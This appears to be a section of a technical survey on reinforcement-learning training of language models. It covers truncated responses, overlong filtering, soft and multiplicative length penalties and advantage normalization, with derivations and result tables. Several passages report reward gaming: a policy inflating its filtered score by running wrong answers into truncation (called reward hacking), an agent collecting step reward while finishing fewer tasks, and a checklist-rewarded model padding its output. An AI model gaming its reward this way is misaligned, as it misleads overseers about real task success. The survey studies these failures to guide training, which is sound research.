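By this standard, the gains of 1.0 to 1.5 points from prefix saving and 1.6 points from VeriGate on the larger model could be due to chance, since neither paper reports repeated training runs. The video-editing study evaluated each model four times and prefix saving used 16 answers per question, but this only measures one trained model's performance more precisely, not how much results vary between training runs.

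Larger effects are more convincing. Removing VeriGate's gate lowered average accuracy by 6 points when training used VeriGate's own step credit, and by 17 points when it used the product of step scores. Fan and colleagues trained both GRPO and their method three times on ALFWorld, and the step term helped in every run. Their comparison of weights is less certain because they ran each weight only once. The 5-point difference between a weight of 0.3 (77.1%) and a weight of 1 (72.1%) is about the same as the difference between the video model's two seeds.

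In the fixed-weight video-editing run, the agent earned more step reward while finishing fewer tasks. One run is enough to show that this failure can happen, but estimating how often it happens would require repeated runs.

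## How to score answers cut off at the length limit

A trainer can score a truncated response as wrong, leave it out of the update (overlong filtering), or apply a penalty that rises as a response nears the limit. The choice can affect much of the training data, because in several of the runs described below the limit cut off 30% or more of the responses at the start of training.

Scoring truncated rollouts as wrong can penalize sound reasoning, but it also gives the policy an incentive to finish. *PAEC* (2026) notes that this may implicitly pressure the policy to avoid long responses. In its training, a 3,072-token limit initially cut off about a tenth of responses. Overlong filtering removes the unfair penalty, but it can also remove the incentive to finish.

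The table shows GRPO advantages for the earlier group of four rollouts, in which A and B are correct, C is wrong, and D reasons soundly but hits the length limit. In the last row, a correct answer receives a reward of 1, a wrong or missing answer receives −1, and D receives a further penalty of 1.

| Treatment of D | A and B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as wrong | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Filtered, but still counted in the group's statistics | +1 | −1 | 0 |
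| Filtered and not counted | +0.71 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Scored as wrong, with the full length penalty | +0.96 | −0.58 | −1.35 |

The two versions of filtering differ more when truncation is common. Suppose C had also hit the length limit. If truncated rollouts still count toward the group's mean and standard deviation, A and B each get an advantage of +1. If they don't count, A and B each get 0, because every remaining rollout is correct.

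### The origin of filtering and the soft penalty

*DAPO* introduced both techniques while training a 32-billion-parameter base model on mathematics. Its default was to punish truncated rollouts, which it thought could confuse the policy about whether its reasoning was valid. The soft penalty adds a term to the reward that depends on the response's length $\ell$:

$$R_{\text{length}}(\ell) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \ell \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[2pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - \ell}{L_{\text{cache}}} & \text{if } L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < \ell \le L_{\max} \\[2pt] -1 & \text{if } \ell > L_{\max}. \end{cases}$$

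*DAPO* set $L_{\max}$ to 20,480 tokens and $L_{\text{cache}}$ to 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens. A correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1.

| Length in tokens | Penalty | Total if correct | Total if wrong or unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

A correct answer that finishes on the last available token still scores higher than a short wrong one, but the penalty discourages further reasoning near the limit. Within the last 4,096 tokens, another 1,000 tokens reduce the reward by 0.24. Since a correct answer scores 2 more than a wrong one, those tokens increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of success by more than 12 percentage points.

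*DAPO* plots accuracy and entropy with and without its treatment of overlong responses, and reports that filtering made training much more stable. It also gives the AIME 2024 score after adding each technique in turn:

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + overlong filtering | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + soft penalty | 41 |
| + averaging over all tokens | 42 |
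| + replacing groups that are all correct or all wrong | 50 |

The gains depend on the order in which the fixes were added. Filtering came first, when the run still had entropy collapse, so it might have added fewer than 6 points in a run that already had the other fixes. On AIME's 30 problems, filtering's gain equals about two more problems solved, and the soft penalty's gain about one.

It is also unclear whether filtering stayed on after the soft penalty was added. The rows suggest that each technique was added to the earlier ones. However, *DAPO* describes the penalty as shaping the reward of truncated rollouts, and filtering would have removed those rollouts from the loss. Its objective for the full method also contains no filter.

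### Why filtering can favor unfinished answers

If truncated rollouts earn zero, the average reward on a prompt is the chance of finishing multiplied by the average reward of the finished answers. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, use this to point out that a policy can improve by finishing more often or by answering better when it finishes.

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves that one form of filtering trains only the second. The paper considers a PPO trainer that drops truncated rollouts from the updates of both the actor (the policy being trained) and the critic. For simplicity, the proof treats a whole response $\tau$ as a single action and ignores clipping.

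Let $C$ be the set of responses that finish, and let $P(C) = \sum_{\tau \in C} \pi_\theta(\tau)$ be the chance of finishing. The average reward among finished responses is

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \frac{\sum_{\tau \in C} \pi_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)}{P(C)}.$$

A critic that trains only on finished responses learns to predict this average, so $V = \mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$. The quotient rule gives the gradient of the average:

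$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \frac{\sum_{\tau \in C} R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(\tau)}{P(C)} - V\,\frac{\nabla_\theta P(C)}{P(C)}.$$

Because $P(C)$ is a sum of probabilities, its gradient is $\sum_{\tau \in C} \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(\tau)$. Substituting this combines the two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \frac{1}{P(C)} \sum_{\tau \in C} \big(R(\tau) - V\big)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(\tau).$$

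The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \sum_{\tau \in C} \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{P(C)} \big(R(\tau) - V\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - V)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \,\big|\, C\big].$$

The last expression is the average update after the trainer drops the truncated rollouts. Training therefore maximizes the reward among finished answers and gives no direct credit for finishing.

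Suppose one policy finishes 90% of its answers and scores 0.6 on those, for an overall score of 0.54. Another finishes 20% and scores 0.8 on those, for an overall score of 0.16. The second policy ranks higher under the filtered objective.

A policy could improve its filtered score without solving any more problems. Out of 100 attempts, the first policy gets 54 right and 36 wrong and leaves 10 unfinished. If it kept writing until it hit the length limit on 30 of the 36 it gets wrong, 54 of its 60 finished answers would be correct. Its filtered score would rise from 0.6 to 0.9, while its overall score would stay at 0.54.

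The proof holds exactly only for whole responses and an accurate critic. In practice, a filtered critic compares each token with the average finished continuation from the same point. Zhou and colleagues note that the identity may not hold in this case.

### What happened in training

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on example solutions, then tested three treatments with PPO. The PPO runs used 200 open-ended programming problems with graded scores, 512 rollouts per batch and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

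- **No filtering:** the reward collapsed repeatedly.
- **Joint filtering of actor and critic:** the reward among finished answers rose, but truncation approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low.
- **Actor-only filtering:** this run was the most stable and had the highest overall reward, but truncation still spiked and the reward dropped near step 160.

On mathematics problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens, joint filtering again led to more truncation and lower scores. Actor-only filtering performed about as well as no filtering at first but later collapsed.

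He, Liu and colleagues had already found a similar effect in GRPO, using a 7-billion-parameter model and a limit of about 8,000 tokens. When they left truncated rollouts out of both the update and the group's statistics, accuracy among finished answers rose, but truncation increased steadily and overall training accuracy fell. They describe this as a form of reward hacking. When they left truncated rollouts out of the update but counted them in the group's statistics, the results were between those of this version and those without filtering.

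Without filtering, the policy first learned to finish its answers within the limit. In the main Skywork run, the limit initially cut off about 40% of responses. Over the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose because truncation fell sharply, even though finished answers became less accurate. They started to improve only after that.

This early pressure to be brief did no lasting harm. After the first stage of training, the model used about 5,400 tokens per AIME problem, down from 12,500. Its accuracy with a 32,000-token limit was similar. Its responses became longer and more accurate in later stages, which had higher limits. In the comparison of filtering methods, all versions reached the same accuracy at 32,000 tokens, so He, Liu and colleagues chose not to filter.

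### Keeping truncated rollouts in the baseline

Actor-only filtering leaves truncated rollouts out of the policy update but trains the critic on them. The critic then predicts the average over all responses, $\mathbb{E}[R]$, and the policy update becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - \mathbb{E}[R])\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \,\big|\, C\big] = \nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[R \mid C] + \big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] - \mathbb{E}[R]\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log P(C).$$

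The second term makes finishing more likely whenever finished answers score above the overall average. Truncated rollouts affect it only by lowering the baseline.

The strength of this push depends on how often the policy fails to finish. For the policy that finishes 90% of its answers, the factor in front of the second term is $0.6 - 0.54 = 0.06$. For the one that finishes 20%, it is $0.8 - 0.16 = 0.64$. The corresponding factors in the unfiltered gradient are 0.6 and 0.8, so actor-only filtering gives the first policy a tenth of the usual incentive to finish and the second policy four fifths. Zhou and colleagues also prove that the error caused by filtering the policy update shrinks to zero as truncation becomes rarer.

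GRPO can do something similar without a critic. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains research agents that use tools, removes every token of an unfinished rollout from the loss but still includes its reward in the group's statistics.

### Training the critic on noisy returns

Keeping truncated rollouts gives the critic noisier data, and the amount of noise varies from prompt to prompt. Zhou and colleagues show why this matters for a critic whose last layer is linear. If $h$ is the vector of features that the critic computes for a state, the average squared size of the gradient for that layer is

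$$\|h\|^2 \Big[\big(V - \mathbb{E}[R]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(R)\Big].$$

The first term in brackets is the critic's error, which shrinks as it learns. The second is the spread of the returns, which remains even if the critic is perfect. Prompts with unpredictable returns can therefore come to dominate the critic's updates.

To balance this, their method divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of its sampled returns:

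$$w = \frac{1}{Z}\cdot\frac{1}{\max(\hat\sigma,\, \varepsilon)},$$

where $Z$ scales the weights to average 1 over the batch, and $\varepsilon$ prevents prompts with nearly identical returns from getting huge weights. Suppose a batch has two prompts, with standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.075. Once the critic's predictions are accurate on average, the first prompt's gradients are typically four times as large if the features are similar. The weights are 0.4 and 1.6, which makes the two contributions equal. The critic's target doesn't change, because the best prediction for each prompt is still its average return.

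EasyPPO combines this weighting with actor-only filtering and smaller critic batches. The trainer caps the size of each critic gradient, so one extreme rollout can shrink the influence of every other rollout in its batch. Splitting 512 rollouts into four batches of 128 limits this effect to one batch, but makes each batch's gradient noisier.

The table gives each method's best validation score on three tasks. FrontierCS consists of open-ended programming problems, and the Search-R1 score is an average over seven datasets in which a model answers questions using a search tool. HL-Gauss PPO and VAPO are other modifications of PPO.

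| Method | FrontierCS | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no filtering | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, actor-only filtering | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

These scores understate the difference in stability because they come from each run's best checkpoint. PPO, VAPO and PPO with actor-only filtering all later fell to nearly zero on Search-R1, while EasyPPO kept its gains. Zhou and colleagues ran each method once per task, then repeated two of them on FrontierCS. Two of the three runs with actor-only filtering alone collapsed, but none of the three EasyPPO runs did.

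The results support the changes to the critic more clearly than they support filtering. On AIME, actor-only filtering by itself scored 3.3 points below PPO without filtering. In tests of the noise weighting on FrontierCS, weighted runs kept their gains with one or four critic batches, while unweighted runs had a temporary drop with one batch and a lasting collapse with four. All of these runs used actor-only filtering, so they do not show whether the improved critic would work as well without it.

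### Conflicting ablations

In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) found that adding DAPO's soft length penalty to a simple recipe made it worse. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps using GRPO, a higher upper clipping limit and a maximum response length of about 15,000 tokens, without filtering or a length penalty. In one ablation they added the soft penalty over the last 4,000 tokens, and in another they also switched to a verifier that marks fewer correct answers as wrong.

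| Version | AIME 2024 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recipe | 55% | 1.2–1.4 |
| With soft penalty | 50% | 0.5–0.6 |
| With soft penalty and more lenient verifier | 45% | 0.5–0.6 |

They conclude that the penalty pushed the policy toward short responses before it had explored enough. The lower entropy is consistent with this but cannot explain the whole decline, because the two modified runs had similar entropy and still differed by 5 points. For the lenient verifier, they suggest stricter marking may have taught the policy to be more precise.

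The penalty had a surprisingly large effect, given that few responses should have been long enough to incur it. In the simple recipe, the average length fell on its own from 7,000–8,000 tokens to 4,000–5,000 within the first 1,000 steps, while the penalty would have started at about 11,000. The penalty may have mattered mainly on hard problems that needed unusually long attempts, but *JustRL* does not test this.

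He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, tested both techniques on CountDown, a task that requires a model to combine given numbers to reach a target. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with filtering, the soft penalty or neither, and kept the rest of DAPO's recipe. Neither technique helped. Filtering produced the longest responses, and the soft penalty produced the shortest, which they think limited exploration.

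Their own method changes how much each rollout counts. It multiplies the summed token gradients of rollout $i$, which has length $L_i$, by

$$x_i = \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{L_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j L_j^{-\alpha}},$$

where $M$ is a constant. With $\alpha = 1$, every rollout in a group has the same total weight, as in the original GRPO, but the update does not shrink as responses grow longer. Truncated rollout D would therefore have a quarter of the group's weight, instead of half when the trainer averages over all tokens. With this weighting in place of token averaging, accuracy on CountDown reached 91.3%, the highest in the comparison.

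*VL Norm* justifies the weights by showing that gradient noise grows roughly in proportion to length, and describes the combined estimate as unbiased. This assumes that length is unrelated to the content of the gradient. But truncated rollouts are long and usually wrong, so the method also gives failures less weight, as a mild form of filtering would.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, use different rules at different limits. They train their 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics in three stages:

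1. **24,000 tokens:** the limit initially cuts off 30–50% of responses, so they filter them out. They expect that scoring so many as zero would penalize long reasoning on hard problems too heavily and destabilize training. After about 100 steps, the truncation rate falls to around 15%.
2. **32,000 tokens:** models enter this stage with 5–10% of responses unfinished. Truncated responses now score zero, which encourages the policy to fit its reasoning within the limit.
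3. **40,000 tokens:** the longer limit encourages the model to use more tokens on difficult problems. Accuracy on the hardest AIME problems rises from 30% to 40%.

They later train on programming problems with a limit of 44,000–48,000 tokens and no filtering. They did not run each stage under both rules, so the results do not show how a stage would have gone under the other rule.

### What could explain the disagreement

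The best direct evidence comes from *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), which compared filtering with a negative reward for truncated rollouts at each stage of training a 7-billion-parameter model. Filtering helped noticeably at 8,000 tokens, where the limit initially cut off about 30% of responses. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000 tokens, penalizing truncated responses worked better:

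| Final-stage training | Test limit | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With filtering | 32,000 | 70.2% | 62.3% | 45.1% |
| With penalty | 32,000 | 71.4% | 63.5% | 48.0% |
| With filtering | 64,000 | 72.4% | 64.5% | 45.7% |
| With penalty | 64,000 | 73.0% | 64.8% | 48.7% |

The penalty's lead on AIME shrank when the models were allowed longer answers at test time, so part of it probably came from learning to finish within 32,000 tokens. The lead was also small compared with the noise from sampling answers, which has a standard deviation of 0.7 points for each AIME 2024 score and about 1 point for the difference between two scores. The 3-point lead on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, did not depend on the test limit.

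This pattern fits the Nemotron-Cascade recipe. Penalizing cut-off responses adds a lot of noise when truncation is common, because many of them may contain sound reasoning. When truncation is rare, the penalty affects little of the data and can still teach the policy to finish within the limit. But the truncation rate doesn't fully explain the pattern, because He, Liu and colleagues saw no lasting benefit from filtering out truncated responses with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, even though that limit initially cut off around 40% of responses.

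Frequent truncation can also leave too little data after filtering. Verma describes a run in which many good rollouts exceeded the length limit. Filtering discarded most of the batch, and the few rollouts left in each group often had the same reward, so the policy stopped learning. Raising the limit fixed the problem. Scoring truncated rollouts as wrong can cause a similar shortage. *DLER* (2025) found that a substantial fraction of prompts gave no signal because all 16 responses scored zero, mostly for exceeding the limit. It solves this by discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling more prompts.

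*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), on coding models, filters a chosen share of eligible truncated responses. A response is ineligible if its last 128 tokens repeat the previous 128. With more filtering, responses grew faster toward the limit, and performance peaked sooner but at a lower level. Filtering 30% of eligible responses made length grow almost as fast as filtering all of them.

However, filtering does not always lead to runaway length. *ScienceIDE* (2026), which trains agents on scientific software, reports that a run without filtering peaked and then collapsed. In one run with filtering, the agent's turns per task fell from 34.7 to 24.5 because it finished earlier. Truncation also fell during Nemotron-Cascade's filtered stage. This may be because these trainers still counted truncated rollouts in the group's statistics, which would have preserved some incentive to finish, or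 because the shorter solutions were more accurate.

The strength of the soft penalty may explain some of the negative results. The table compares the three settings, assuming that *VL Norm* used its maximum response length as $L_{\max}$.

| Study | Maximum length | Penalty starts at | Correct answer at the limit earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | 20,480 | 80% of the maximum | more than a short wrong answer |
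| *JustRL* | about 15,000 | about 73% | more than a short wrong answer |
| *VL Norm* | 3,072 | 33% | the same as a short wrong answer |

*VL Norm* spread the penalty over 2,048 tokens and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the full penalty canceled the reward for being correct. Its result is therefore weak evidence against DAPO's milder penalty. The penalty in *JustRL* was close to DAPO's, so its strength is unlikely to explain the harm there.

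A more plausible explanation for that conflict is that the starting models differed, although nobody has tested this. *DAPO* began with a base model whose responses grew longer during training, so a penalty could restrain responses that would otherwise have reached the limit. *JustRL* began with a model that already wrote long solutions, and these became shorter without a penalty. *JustRL* also allowed up to 32,000 tokens at test time, about twice the training limit, so being able to use long attempts may have mattered more in its evaluation.

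Some harm may also appear only in long runs. The versions in *JustRL* did not separate until about step 2,000, but the CountDown comparison in *VL Norm* lasted 1,000 steps.

Chance is another possible explanation, since neither *DAPO* nor *JustRL* reports repeated training runs for its ablations. When Zhou and colleagues ran actor-only filtering three times with different starting critics, two runs collapsed and one did not, so a single run could have supported either conclusion.

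## Penalties on length, repetition and mixed languages

Trainers also use penalties to discourage responses that finish within the limit but are needlessly long, repeat themselves or switch language partway.

### Why responses grow

Part of the growth occurs because the original GRPO divides each rollout's loss by its length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that this weakens the penalty on a wrong answer as the answer gets longer. In the earlier group of four rollouts, each of C's 500 tokens gets −0.002, while each of D's 2,000 tokens gets −0.0005. The update is the same as if an unbiased policy gradient penalized D's failure only a quarter as much as C's. A policy that cannot solve a problem can therefore reduce its penalty by writing a longer answer. Among correct answers, the division favors shorter ones.

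Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant and also drops the division by the standard deviation. Wrong answers then stayed much shorter.

Length can also grow because the reward favors it. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) notes that learned reward models often give higher scores to verbose answers. A program that checks answers does not reward length directly, but more reasoning may slightly raise the chance of success, and the extra length is not penalized.

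Checklist rewards create a similar incentive. *Learning to Learn from Context* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long documents and rewarded it for each checklist item it satisfied. The median length of its reasoning grew from 7,626 to 10,481 tokens. The model also failed more often on items that forbade made-up content, apparently because it wrote more to satisfy more items.

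Extra reasoning can lower accuracy as well. *The Halt Vector* (Jayabahu and Adeleke, 2026) found that, as it kept reasoning, a 7-billion-parameter model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 21.0% of problems and a wrong answer to a correct one on 5.1%. Stopping at the best moment would have raised accuracy from 66.4% to 82.3%. Finding that moment requires knowing the answer, so 82.3% is an upper limit on what better stopping could achieve.

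### Three forms of length penalty

An additive penalty subtracts a cost from the task reward $R$ whatever the result. If $\ell$ is the response's length and $L$ a reference length,

$$R_{\text{add}} = R - \lambda\,\frac{\ell}{L}.$$

A success-gated penalty applies only to correct answers:

$$R_{\text{gate}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \lambda\,\ell/L & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

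A multiplicative penalty scales the task reward. Li and colleagues call their version GR3 and compare each response with the group's average length $\bar\ell$:

$$R_{\text{mult}} = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}.$$

The table applies the three rules to the earlier group, with $\lambda = \alpha = 0.1$ and $L = 2{,}000$.

| Rollout | Additive | Success-gated | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
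| A, 600 tokens, correct | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.943 |
| B, 900 tokens, correct | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.917 |
| C, 500 tokens, wrong | −0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| D, 2,000 tokens, truncated | −0.100 | 0 | 0 |

Only the additive rule gives a short failed response more reward than a long one, which changes how much reasoning is worthwhile on hard problems. With these settings, the penalty for another 1,000 tokens is 0.05. Under the additive rule, the extra tokens must raise the chance of success by 5 percentage points to offset this penalty, whatever the problem. Under the gated rule, the penalty applies only when the policy succeeds, so the required gain is about 4.5 points on a problem it solves 90% of the time and 0.5 points on one it solves 10% of the time. On a problem the policy can never solve, the additive rule gives the most reward for giving up at once, while the gated rule gives the same reward at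 any length.

The multiplicative rule is also gated when rewards are 0 or 1, because a wrong answer's reward stays 0 when scaled. It differs when rewards are graded, since a response worth 0.5 loses half as much as one worth 1. Graded rewards can also be handled by comparing lengths only among responses that pass a quality check. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) does this for a model that predicts shopping searches. Compared with a reward for quality alone, its full reward cut the median reasoning length from 62 to 14 tokens and raised quality from 73.2% to 78.6%. The full reward has several other parts, so the length rule may not account for all of the improvement.

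Li and colleagues found that an additive penalty reduced the task reward at every weight they tried, while the task reward kept rising under the multiplicative rule. They explain that a policy can always increase an additive reward by writing less, whether or not it solves the problem.

### How normalization magnifies a small penalty

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so even a very small penalty can dominate the update. Suppose four answers are all correct and a mild length penalty gives them rewards of 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. The group would contribute nothing to the update without the penalty, but the penalty gives the longest correct answer an advantage of −1.34, which is larger in magnitude than a wrong answer's advantage when half the group is correct.

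| Group of four | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| One wrong | 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, 0 | +0.60, +0.58, +0.55, −1.73 |
| All wrong, additive penalty | 0, −0.01, −0.02, −0.03 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| All wrong, gated or multiplicative penalty | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Making the penalty a hundred times smaller would not change the first row, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. A single wrong answer restores the intended proportions. The distortion therefore arises mainly on easy problems, and also on impossible ones if the penalty is additive.

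The multiplicative rule does not escape it. Li and colleagues write the length factor as $S$, with mean $\mu_S$, and split the centered reward into three parts:

$$RS - \mathbb{E}[RS] = R\,(S - \mu_S) + \mu_S\,(R - \mu_R) - \operatorname{Cov}(R,S).$$

The length term $S - \mu_S$ is multiplied by $R$, so it has no effect on a response with zero reward. But if every answer is correct, only $S - \mu_S$ remains, and the division scales it up to full strength. Li and colleagues also adjust $\alpha$ so that the penalty does not overturn the advantages of representative good answers. This helps in mixed groups, but when every answer is correct, a small $\alpha$ almost cancels out in the division.

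Their experiments include a gated penalty by Arora and Zanette that standardizes lengths within the group. The table shows accuracy and average tokens after 800 training steps.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Standardized penalty, weight 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
| Standardized penalty, weight 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
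| GR3 | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

Making the weight 20 times larger barely changed the length, as expected if normalization had canceled the weight. Accuracy fell only on MATH-500, the easier benchmark, which also fits this explanation. However, GR3 gets the same full-strength signal in all-correct groups and lost no accuracy, so normalization cannot be the whole explanation.

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, saw a similar pattern. They compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO and a plain linear penalty to a model trained without a penalty. The penalized model scored 9 points lower on grade-school problems (76.1% against 85.1%) but only 1.7 points lower on AIME 2025. The comparison changes the algorithm as well as the reward, because they trained the model without a penalty using RLOO, a relative of GRPO that subtracts the average reward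 of the other rollouts and does not divide by the standard deviation.

### Keeping the penalty in proportion

The solutions differ in where they remove the division. The table compares them on four correct answers of 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300 tokens. For scale, the last column shows the advantage of a correct answer of about 1,000 tokens when half the group fails.

| Method | Shortest answer | Longest answer | Correct answer, half the group wrong |
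|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a linear penalty | +1.34 | −1.34 | about +1 |
| Powered length penalty | +0.011 | −0.010 | +0.75 |
| Separate length advantage, weight 0.2 | +0.08 | −0.08 | about +0.67 |
| Division by the number of correct answers | +0.06 | −0.06 | +0.25 |
| Discarding all-correct groups | 0 | 0 | about +1 |

*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces the powered length penalty, which gives a correct answer of $\ell$ tokens a reward of $1 + \alpha/\ell^{\gamma}$ and a wrong answer 0. With $\alpha = 4$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, a correct answer of 300 tokens earns 0.068 more than one of 600, but one of 7,000 tokens earns only 0.008 more than one of 10,000. The pressure to be brief is therefore weaker on problems that need long solutions. This works because Ling and colleagues train with RLOO rather than GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation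 of the group's rewards and would stretch both gaps to the same size.

Ling and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on grade-school problems. On these problems, its answers shrank from 1,629 to 218 tokens, and accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.1%. On AIME 2024, length fell from 12,816 to 9,056 tokens and accuracy was about the same. The training limit was 2,000 tokens, so the experiment never used the part of the formula that spares long solutions. The AIME answers must have become shorter because of what the model learned on easy problems.

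Peng and colleagues identify another flaw in the gated penalty. If a share $\rho$ of the group is correct, with average length $\bar L_C$, and each token costs $\gamma$, the advantage of a correct answer before any division is

$$A_i = (1 - \rho) - \gamma\,\big(\ell_i - \rho\,\bar L_C\big).$$

A fair comparison would measure each correct answer's length against $\bar L_C$, the average for correct answers, but the wrong answers dilute this baseline to $\rho \bar L_C$. Suppose a group of eight has two correct answers, of 800 and 1,200 tokens, and the penalty is 0.0001 per token. Their advantages are 0.695 and 0.655, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 under the fair comparison. The dilution lowers both advantages by $\gamma(1-\rho)\bar L_C$ but leaves the gap between them at 0.04, so it does not exaggerate the preference for short answers. The reduction is 0.075 here but would be 0.6 if the correct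 answers averaged 8,000 tokens, so the rule weakens the incentive to be correct most on hard problems with long solutions.

Their method computes the length advantage separately, among correct answers only, and multiplies it by a fixed weight and by $\rho$. It still standardizes the lengths but applies the weight afterward, so standardization doesn't cancel the weight. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 68.5% on four benchmarks with 4,908 tokens, compared with 68.1% and 6,061 tokens under RLOO without a penalty.

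Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpThink*, normalize advantages by the number of correct answers in the group instead of the standard deviation, so updates get smaller as the policy solves a problem more often. With the standard deviation, their 1.5-billion-parameter model again did worse on the easier benchmark, scoring 4.8 points lower on MATH-500, but it scored 6.6 points higher on AIME 2024, where it also wrote 63% more tokens.

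The simplest solution is to apply the penalty only after discarding groups in which every answer is correct. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) filters groups by their original rewards, so a difference in length alone can never produce an update.

### When length penalties cost accuracy

*ExpThink* applies a strong length penalty. It records the shortest correct answer the policy has found for each problem. A correct answer within 10% of that length earns 1, a longer correct answer earns $r_{\text{pen}}$, and a wrong answer earns 0.

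| $r_{\text{pen}}$ | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9% | 12,019 | 81.0% | 4,636 |
| 0.7 | 35.8% | 7,557 | 84.8% | 2,343 |
| 0.5 (default) | 28.8% | 5,350 | 82.2% | 1,417 |
| 0.3 | 16.9% | 2,781 | 70.4% | 651 |
| 0 | 7.9% | 1,510 | 43.6% | 314 |

At zero, a long correct answer earns no more reward than a wrong one, and the model learned to write short answers that were mostly wrong. The record may have made this worse because it can only fall. One lucky guess in 100 tokens would leave every later solution of more than 110 tokens without a reward. Bian and colleagues present the default as improving both accuracy and brevity. It does improve both over the untrained model, but it scores 7 points lower on AIME than the milder setting.

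A length penalty can also shorten responses below its threshold, because a policy does not learn a separate length for every problem. Wu and colleagues tested a penalty that started at 8,000 tokens and reduced the reward to zero at 16,000. The median reasoning length fell to 4,012 tokens, about half the length at which the penalty began. Accuracy on CL-bench, a benchmark of questions about long documents, was 20.9%, compared with 24.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 22.8% before any reinforcement learning.

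An additive, ungated length penalty, which Li and colleagues found harmful at every weight, can work better when another part of the reward pushes length up. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds $\delta(1 - \ell/L)$ to a reward for correct answers, format and checklist items. Length settled at a stable level without collapsing. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 69.9% at $\delta = 0.15$, 69.0% without the penalty and 68.8% at $\delta = 0.2$. The best weight leads by only about a point, which could be due to chance on benchmarks of this size.

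Kim and colleagues use a gated penalty for a 4-billion-parameter coding agent. A successful attempt of $n$ tokens earns 1 up to a free allowance of $N$ tokens, and beyond it

$$R = 1 - \alpha \ln(n/N).$$

Each doubling of the length adds the same penalty, about $0.69\alpha$, so an extra token adds less in a long attempt than in a short one. They introduced the penalty in the third of five training rounds because attempts kept getting longer and checkpoints that produced very long ones were harder to improve. It limited the growth without noticeably reducing performance, and the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified rose from 53.1% after the second round to 61.5% after the fifth. Each round also added new tasks, so this rise does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

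### One penalty for the whole response

All these rules give each response a single number, which does not show where the reasoning should have stopped. Jayabahu and Adeleke argue that such penalties only trim the longest responses. In their experiments, the penalties did not change the point at which the model could first answer correctly, and length limits tailored to each problem did no better than a simple penalty applied to every problem.

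They propose changing the model's internal activity instead. They found a direction in its activations that makes it stop reasoning sooner, then trained the model on 24 problems to shift its activations in that direction on its own once it could answer. Reasoning became about 24% shorter on five new benchmarks at roughly the same accuracy, and the cuts were larger where more of the reasoning was unnecessary. They do not claim to beat a well-tuned length penalty.

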